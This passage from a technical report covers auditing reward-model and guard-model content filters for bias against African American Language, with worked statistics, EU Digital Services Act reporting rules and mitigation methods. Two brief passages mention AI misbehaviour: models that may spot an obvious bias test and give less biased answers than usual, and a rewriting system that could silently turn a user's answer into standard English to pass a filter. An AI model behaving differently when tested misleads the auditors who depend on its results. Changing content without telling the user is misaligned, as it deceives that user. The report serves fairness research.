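Their reason for avoiding matched pairs is good, though. A filter could treat both versions of every pair alike and still block one group more often because of the topics that group writes about. An auditor can detect this with labelled natural texts by comparing how often the filter blocks each group's acceptable posts.

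### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. An auditor takes 1,000 matched pairs that people judged acceptable in both dialects and runs all 2,000 texts through the filter.

| | AAL version blocked | AAL version allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WME version blocked | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| WME version allowed | 77 | 873 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 5% for WME and 11.5% for AAL, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Mire and colleagues used to compare reward models' accuracy in the two dialects, can show whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the 911 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If dialect made no difference, the other 89 pairs should split about evenly between those blocked only in WME and those blocked only in AAL. The test statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

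$$\chi^2 = \frac{(77 - 12)^2}{77 + 12} \approx 47.5$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 47.5 or higher less than once in 100 billion audits.

The test doesn't say how large the gap is, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval. With $b = 77$, $c = 12$ and $n = 1{,}000$ pairs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(b + c) - (b - c)^2 / n}}{n} \approx 0.0092$$

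The 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 2.3, with an interval from about 1.8 to 2.9. If the auditor had used 1,000 unrelated texts in each dialect and found the same rates, the interval for the gap would have been wider, from 4.1 to 8.9 points.

The auditor then runs 400 harmful pairs. The filter lets both versions through in 48 pairs, only the WME version in 32, and only the AAL version in 8. The false negative rate is therefore 20% for WME and 14% for AAL, and McNemar's statistic is 14.4. The filter blocks more AAL than WME among both harmless and harmful texts, as one would expect if all AAL texts scored lower.

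If the filter had instead missed 25% of the harmful AAL texts, it would be worse at telling harmful from harmless texts in AAL, and even a separate cut-off for AAL couldn't bring both error rates down to the WME level. An audit of harmless texts alone can't distinguish these two situations.

The AUC measures make the original gap look mild. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the example's error rates imply an AUC of 0.96 within WME. For AAL, with WME as the background, the subgroup AUC would be 0.95, the BPSN AUC 0.93 and the BNSP AUC 0.97. An auditor who reported only AUCs could easily dismiss the 0.03 difference between the WME AUC and the BPSN AUC, even though the filter wrongly blocks AAL more than twice as often as WME.

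### Sample size and the number of groups

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the size of the gap it should be able to detect. Let $g$ be the gap and $s$ the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. For an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, s}{g^2}$$

| Gap between false positive rates | Pairs with different decisions | Acceptable pairs needed |
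|---|---|---|
| 6.5 points | 8.9% | 165 |
| 2 points | 4% | 785 |
| 1 point | 3% | 2,355 |

The 2,365 existing human-written pairs would barely be enough to find a one-point gap, and only if labellers judged nearly all of them acceptable. Natural texts don't come in pairs, so they require more labelling. To distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 6%, an auditor would need about 8,200 acceptable texts from each group. False negatives are even harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 posts from a forum where 2% are harmful would contain only about 200 harmful ones.

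These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Sentences made from the same template aren't, so a hundred templates filled with fifty group names provide much less information than 5,000 separate posts. The auditor can account for this by randomly selecting whole templates many times, recalculating the results each time, and measuring how much they vary.

Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Mire and colleagues used Holm's correction, which sorts the $k$ results from the smallest p-value to the largest. The smallest must be below $0.05/k$, the next below $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms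 among the reported differences. It finds the last position $i$ in the sorted list where the p-value is at most $0.05\,i/k$ and accepts every result up to that point.

Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four differences would be significant at the 0.05 level. Three remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and two after a Holm correction. Holm suits an audit that will lead to a public accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding which groups to examine more closely.

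### How the design of an audit changes its result

Two studies from 2026 show how much an audit's result can depend on its design, though they tested language models that make decisions about people, not reward models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and used the applicants' names to signal race and gender. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when they ranked several requests side by side.

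The size of the bias also depended on how obvious the test was. When the models divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, they mostly split it equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the gap was $121. Lukk balanced the names and situations across many prompts, so the situations can't explain the difference. One likely explanation is that models detect an obvious test for bias and give less biased answers. If so, showing a model both versions of a matched pair together would understate its bias.

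Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, about half the difference Lukk had found. List order mattered at least as much as race, with applicants listed first gaining 0.11 places in the ranking.

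The results also cast doubt on the idea that equal treatment in an obvious test conceals bias. Models ranked applicants equally whenever their applications differed only in a name that signalled race, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They may have ranked the applicants equally because the applications were otherwise identical.

Matched pairs may understate the bias of a reward model that compares two answers in a single input, such as those Kumar and colleagues trained. The order of the answers may also affect the result. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options changed up to 72.6% of a model's choices. Neither concern applies to a reward model that scores one text at a time, because it never receives both versions of a pair together. The $36 and $121 gaps therefore don't mean that matched pairs understate its bias.

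Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data to test whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An auditor of a reward model can run a similar test by lowering the scores of all AAL texts until the filter blocks another 2% of the acceptable ones, then checking whether the analysis detects the change.

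The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable. If the limit is 2 points, a confidence interval from −1 to 1 supports concluding that the filter treats the dialects about equally. An interval from −1 to 5 leaves the question open, even though the difference isn't significant. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they couldn't in lending or triage, where their tests were less sensitive.

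They also caught an error in their own work. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names in that part of the test belonged to different applications. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect was −0.01. An auditor who tests only some of the matched pairs has to keep both versions of each.

Finally, the auditor should save the scores as well as the decisions. Jev, a commercial decision model in the audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, chose "unknown" for 99.5% of ambiguous questions from the stereotype test BBQ, so it looked almost free of bias. But the probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes. A reward model could likewise have equal blocking rates at one cut-off and unequal rates at another.

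### Auditing a closed model

An auditor can test a model without its weights, as long as they can submit texts and get scores back. Song and colleagues tested Nemotron through an online interface, and Mozo Quesada's team did the same with Jev. If a service returns only "allowed" or "blocked", the auditor can still calculate error rates and run McNemar's test, but can't calculate the AUC measures. The provider might also change the model during the audit, so it makes sense to submit the same few hundred texts at the start and the end.

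A filter inside a chatbot is much harder to test from outside. The chatbot writes the answers, so an outsider can't submit matched pairs of them. A refusal might also come from the chatbot rather than the filter. A proper audit requires the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some outsiders such a right, but only for very large platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must undergo independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of the Act's most important innovations because critics have long seen platforms' own reports as public relations. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks, and the organisation AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. Other researchers can get only public data, which wouldn't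 include the posts a filter has blocked.

The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many chats don't involve a web search, so it is unclear whether the rules cover them. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even if it does, a right to request data may not include a right to run test texts through a filter.

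### Error reporting under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission, online intermediaries, including forums and social networks, have had to publish yearly reports on their content moderation since February 17, 2024. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires services that moderate automatically to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" in these reports. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

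The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. This duty would therefore cover a reward model that filters forum posts, but probably not one that filters a chatbot's own answers.

Article 15 doesn't require separate error rates for dialects or social groups, nor does it define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) criticise the term as too vague. They point out that the usual definition, the share of correct decisions, is unsuitable when one kind of text is much rarer than the other, and that the Act doesn't specify which texts or labels to use.

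Overall accuracy would reveal little about the filter in the worked example. If 2% of a forum's posts are harmful and a tenth are in AAL, the filter would make the right decision on 94.7% of WME posts and 88.5% of AAL posts, but the forum could report an overall accuracy of 94.1%. A filter that blocked nothing would score higher, at 98%.

Wei and colleagues wrote before the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced standard forms. Platforms had to start collecting data for these in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. They make reports easier to compare, but someone still has to find the errors. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines Meta's disclosures and concludes that counts of automated decisions cannot reveal mistakes without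 human judgment.

Appeals provide some of that judgment. Larger platforms must let users appeal removals, have qualified staff supervise the decisions, and report each year how many removals they reverse. But reversals include only the false positives that someone appealed. If AAL speakers were less likely to appeal, because they expected to lose or had already left the platform, the figures would understate the filter's errors on their posts.

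## Ways to reduce the disparities, and what they cost

If an audit shows that a filter blocks too much acceptable AAL, the easiest response is to lower the cut-off so that the filter blocks less of everything. This takes a minute and needs no new data, but it does little to reduce the disparity.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the scores in each group of texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Acceptable WME texts average 0 and harmful WME texts average −2. AAL texts average 0.447 lower than WME texts, whether acceptable or harmful.

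| Cut-off | Acceptable WME blocked | Acceptable AAL blocked | Harmful WME caught | Harmful AAL caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.645 for everyone | 5% | 11.5% | 64% | 79% |
| −2.092 for everyone | 1.8% | 5% | 46% | 64% |
| −1.645 for WME, −2.092 for AAL | 5% | 5% | 64% | 64% |

The lower cut-off reduces the false positive rate for AAL to 5%, but the filter then misses more than half of the harmful WME texts. It also blocks acceptable AAL 2.7 times as often as acceptable WME, up from 2.3 times.

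On a forum with 10,000 posts a day, of which 2% are harmful and 10% are in AAL, lowering the cut-off would spare about 345 acceptable posts a day and let through about 35 more harmful ones. Only 64 of the spared posts would be in AAL, so most of the benefit would go to people the filter wasn't treating unfairly.

### Separate cut-offs by group

In the last row of the table, AAL has its own cut-off. This has the same effect as adding 0.447 to every AAL score, which cancels the penalty exactly.

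The AAL cut-off works so well only because the example assumes the same penalty for harmful and acceptable AAL texts. If harmful AAL texts averaged −2, like harmful WME texts, the cut-off would catch 46% of them instead of 64%, and people who read a lot of AAL would see more abuse.

The bigger difficulty is that the filter has to infer the dialect of each text. The statistical model that Mire and colleagues used gave their human-written AAL texts an average AAL probability of only 0.39, so a filter that relied on it would probably miss many of them and apply the stricter cut-off. An abusive WME post with a few AAL spellings might also get the lenient cut-off, if those spellings cause the detector to misclassify it without lowering its score much. And some users will reasonably object to being sorted by a proxy for race, even when the aim is to help.

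Asking users about their race or dialect wouldn't fill all the gaps in the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data, partly because people decline to give it. Missing labels change the measured disparity and can also change the recommended remedy.

A filter can detect an identity term such as "Muslim" in the text without guessing. But a lenient cut-off for every text with that word would also let through more attacks on Muslims.

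### Swapping the openings in training data

A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to remove the penalty itself. Kumar and colleagues tried this for openings such as "I am a woman". They made three extra versions of each preference pair, added randomly chosen openings to the two answers in each, and kept the original label for which answer was better.

Randomly assigning an opening such as "I am a woman" to the better or worse answer in training pairs should shrink a reward model's bonus for that opening. Suppose the model scores the better answer 1 point higher before adding a bonus of 0.5 to whichever answer has the opening. If the better answer has it, the gap is 1.5, and training pushes the bonus up with a strength of 1 − σ(1.5) = 0.18. If the worse answer has it, the gap is only 0.5, and training pushes the bonus down with a strength of 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38. Random assignment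 makes both cases equally common, so the stronger downward push shrinks the bonus.

Before augmentation, the Llama 2 7B model trained on legal advice votes had an average win-rate deviation of 0.44 for the gender openings and 0.37 for the race openings, where 0.5 is the maximum. Both sets of openings changed its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. Kumar and colleagues give the results after augmentation only as charts and descriptions. The changes in accuracy became substantially smaller, and neither "I am a woman" nor "I am a man" had a clear advantage. The same was true of the race openings. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs hardly fell.

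The benefit partly carried over to openings the model hadn't trained on. A model trained with race openings was less sensitive to gender openings than an untreated model, but more sensitive than one trained with gender openings.

The untreated legal advice model had scored answers with any of these openings above answers without one, but as a side effect of augmentation, the augmented models scored answers without an opening clearly higher. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to ignore irrelevant information, but a model that ignored the openings would score answers the same with or without them. In a filter, this side effect could make posts in which people say who they are more likely to fall below the cut-off.

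Training and testing one model on one dataset with one set of openings took only about 40 GPU-hours, or less than two days on a single GPU, although training on augmented data takes longer. The developer also has to list the openings in advance, but people mention their identity in far more ways than "I am black."

### Adding dialect data and raters

The equivalent for dialect would be to rewrite randomly chosen answers in AAL. No one seems to have tested this on a reward model. Software could do the rewriting cheaply, but the model might learn only to stop penalizing the software's mistakes.

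It also matters how the new pairs are put together. If both answers in a pair are in AAL, a fixed penalty on AAL cancels out of the loss and training leaves it in place. Such pairs could still teach the model to tell good AAL answers from bad ones. To remove the penalty, a developer needs pairs that set the two dialects against each other. One option is to take two versions of the same answer and label them as equally good. If $d$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a tie is

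$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$.

The main obstacle is a shortage of AAL data. Web text contains very little AAL, and the dialect audit's 2,365 human-written pairs are too few to split comfortably between training and testing. Nobody knows how many pairs would be enough. Writing even 10,000 good pairs would take AAL speakers a long time, and the developer should pay them properly for it.

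Developers can also ask people from the groups concerned to judge texts that others misread. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting AAL speakers or experts to label toxicity data. But no study seems to have trained a reward model on their judgments and measured whether its dialect bias fell. AAL speakers might prefer a chatbot that answers in WME, so a developer who wants a filter should ask them whether a text is harmful rather than which of two answers they like better.

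### Debiasing methods

Zhou and colleagues tested cheaper methods on toxicity detectors, using a collection of 86,000 tweets. In one method, debiased training, the developer trains the detector alongside a simple model that sees only the estimated dialect. The simple model learns whatever can be predicted from dialect alone, so the detector is less likely to rely on dialect. The developer then discards the simple model. Another method trains the detector only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for it to learn, because shortcuts are more likely to work on the easy ones.

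The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 translate AAL tweets into white-aligned English. When a tweet was labeled "toxic" but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAL tweets, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

| Training method | Harmless AAL tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap between authors |
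|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Debiased training did almost nothing to reduce the disparities. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAL but barely changed the gap between Black and white authors, which Zhou's team measured on a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. Correcting the labels reduced both the false positives and the gap the most, even with crude machine translation. A gap of 3.7 points remained, but nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so some of it could reflect real differences in what people wrote.

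The false positive rates also depend on the original labels, which the researchers consider biased. Because the corrections only turned "toxic" into "harmless", the new detector may miss more real abuse in AAL. The main results don't show how often this happens.

The bias against identity terms was easier to reduce. The untreated detector flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group in neutral terms. Training on the hardest tweets cut this to 6.3%, while overall accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.5%.

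Correcting labels is unlikely to help reward models as much, because their preference data contains so little AAL to mislabel. Most research on debiasing reward models deals with style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on edited answers to reduce their preference for length, jargon and vagueness. Its measure of preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. For length, the measure fell only from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. The fine-tuning lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

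*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method that adds a superficial feature the model overrates to the rejected answer, leaves the chosen answer unchanged, and trains the model on the resulting pair. This makes sense for padding but would be harmful with AAL, because a model that saw AAL only in rejected answers would learn to penalise it. A developer would have to add AAL at random to both chosen and rejected answers, as Kumar and colleagues did with their openings.

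Another option is to average the scores of several reward models, which requires running all of them on every text. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), earlier work found that such ensembles can reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors. All 17 models in the dialect audit scored the original WME answers above their AAL translations, so averaging wouldn't remove that preference. It might help on human-written texts, where the models didn't all favor the same dialect.

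#### Fairness as part of the training objective

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the training of the reward model. Its method, FARO, calculates the average probability that the model gives to the answer people preferred, separately for each demographic group. If these averages differ by more than a set tolerance, FARO adds a penalty to the training loss and increases it until the gap closes. When comparing groups, one variant also accounts for whether the model ranked the pair correctly, and another accounts for a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

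The researchers trained small models on PRISM, the preference dataset that records who its participants are. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the bias score of Gemma 2 2B fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the version of FARO. Accuracy on these questions fell by at most about a point. The other two models also improved. However, the researchers compared the trained models with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the fairness constraint, so some of the improvement could come from ordinary preference training.

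FARO as published has a more basic problem for a filter, because its constraints depend only on the difference between two scores. A reward model could take 5 points off every AAL text and still satisfy them, as long as both answers in each pair were in AAL. A developer would need to rewrite the constraints to apply to the scores of acceptable texts in each group, and would need labels for group and harm. The guarantee that Choi and colleagues prove is also weakest for the smallest group in the data, which may well be the group that most needs it.

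Choi and colleagues criticise separate cut-offs for leaving the model's probabilities uncorrected. In their test on employment records, however, a classifier with adjusted thresholds had about the same average calibration error (0.109) as the versions of FARO (0.105 to 0.114). The criticism is right in principle, but a filter that only allows or blocks content doesn't use the probabilities.

### Replacing the reward model with a guard model

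All of these repairs leave a developer with a score that was never meant to measure harm, a problem that a guard model avoids. *Shieldstral* presents a 3-billion-parameter model that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the operator's question, with a cut-off of 0.5. The model was trained on yes-or-no labels for individual texts, so its cut-off, unlike a reward model's zero, marks the boundary between the two answers.

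Shieldstral is also accurate for its size. Its average F1 score on text benchmarks was 84.9%, the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times larger. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts flagged. On policies absent from its training data, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the larger model. It needs only one output token, while the larger model writes out its reasoning first. For a small project, switching to such a model probably costs less than repairing a reward model.

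None of this shows that Shieldstral treats groups equally, because its main results are broken down by benchmark, not by dialect or social group. Its training data, about 45 million examples, came from public datasets, including collections on toxicity and hate speech, the kind of data in which earlier studies found biased labels. Its developers used a language model to check the labels and removed examples where the model's label differed from the original. But a model biased against AAL could easily assign the same wrong "toxic" label.

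#### What a written policy can change

Audits of other guard models give reason to worry. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged whether its use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these judges was low across the three slurs combined, and for the n-word nearly every model agreed with them less often than expected by chance.

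WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This is partly because the test misused the tool, which its makers designed for requests to chatbots. Most of the models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Guard models are appealing because an operator can correct them by editing the policy. Chance and Chang tried this with Google's ShieldGemma, adding a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the rules. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang conclude that the new policy made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it better at telling the two apart. This may be slightly harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but the edit clearly risks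 letting more abuse through, as lowering a cut-off would.

Instructions defining reclaimed and derogatory use helped some general-purpose models and made others worse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't take such instructions in this test.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines how often guard models flag web sentences that mention different groups.

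| Guard model | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

These are flag rates, not error rates, and they cover only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. A word list for sexual content had flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people, so some of the gap may be due to text from pornography sites. Still, three models from different organisations all showed a gap in the same direction.

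The closest evidence on AAL comes from the study of image-request filters, in which one open-source filter flagged harmful requests in AAL twice as often as the same requests in standard English. A developer who switches to a guard model should therefore repeat the reward model's audit on it, using the same texts.

### Human review and appeals

Human moderators can catch errors that no retraining removes. On the forum in the earlier example, the original cut-off would block about 685 posts a day, about 554 of them acceptable. At a minute per post, checking them all would take more than 11 hours a day. AAL writers would still have to wait for approval more than twice as often as others.

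Appeals take less moderator time because moderators review only the posts someone complains about. But appeals can make the disparity worse. If WME writers successfully appeal 20% of wrongful blocks and AAL writers 10%, the share of acceptable posts that stay blocked falls from 5% to 4% for WME and from 11.5% to 10.4% for AAL, so the ratio of AAL to WME rises from 2.3 to 2.6. Neither method finds the harmful posts that the filter let through.

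No study seems to have tested whether review or appeals reduce group disparities in a filter like this. The nearest evidence comes from Stranisci and colleagues, who asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from their data. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This suggests that human review would reverse many decisions, but it isn't a false positive rate. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to remove a text from training data, not from a forum.

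Reviewers have their own biases, too. Crowdworkers rated AAL tweets as less offensive when they knew which dialect the tweets were in, so a moderator who doesn't recognise AAL could confirm the filter's mistake. Some reviewers should therefore be AAL speakers.

The system can also rewrite a flagged chatbot answer instead of blocking it, though a forum can't do this with its users' posts. Hu and colleagues tested rewriting on their 1,250 conversations. The filter flagged about 120 answers, a language model rewrote them, and 117 of the rewrites passed the same filter. Users saw the same number of harmful answers as with blocking. Each rewrite took about half a second on average. Some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out information that could have helped keep the user safe. Hu and colleagues didn't test dialect. If the filter penalised AAL, the easiest way to pass it would be to rewrite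 the answer in WME, so the system would change the dialect without telling the user instead of blocking the answer.

### Ranking answers instead of blocking them

A developer could also keep the reward model and use it only to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Baseline differences between prompts then don't matter, and the developer doesn't have to set a cut-off.

However, dialect bias can matter even more when a reward model chooses between answers than when it filters them. Suppose two answers say the same thing, one in AAL and one in WME, and the effect size is 0.68, the average that Mire and colleagues found for translated answers. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the reward model picks the WME version 75% of the time. With the same bias and a correlation of 0.9 between paired scores, a cut-off that blocks 5% of acceptable WME texts would block only about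 9% of acceptable AAL texts. Because the penalty is small but consistent, it usually decides the choice between two nearly equal answers, even though it rarely pushes a text below a cut-off far from most scores. Real candidates also differ in content, so the model would pick the WME version less often than in this example.

The developer can avoid most of this by having the chatbot write all the candidates in one dialect. A fixed penalty then lowers every score equally, so it can't change the order. The ranking may still be somewhat less reliable in AAL, since accuracy fell by 4 points on the translated answers. Because every candidate might be harmful, the developer would still need a guard model to screen them before the reward model ranks the rest.
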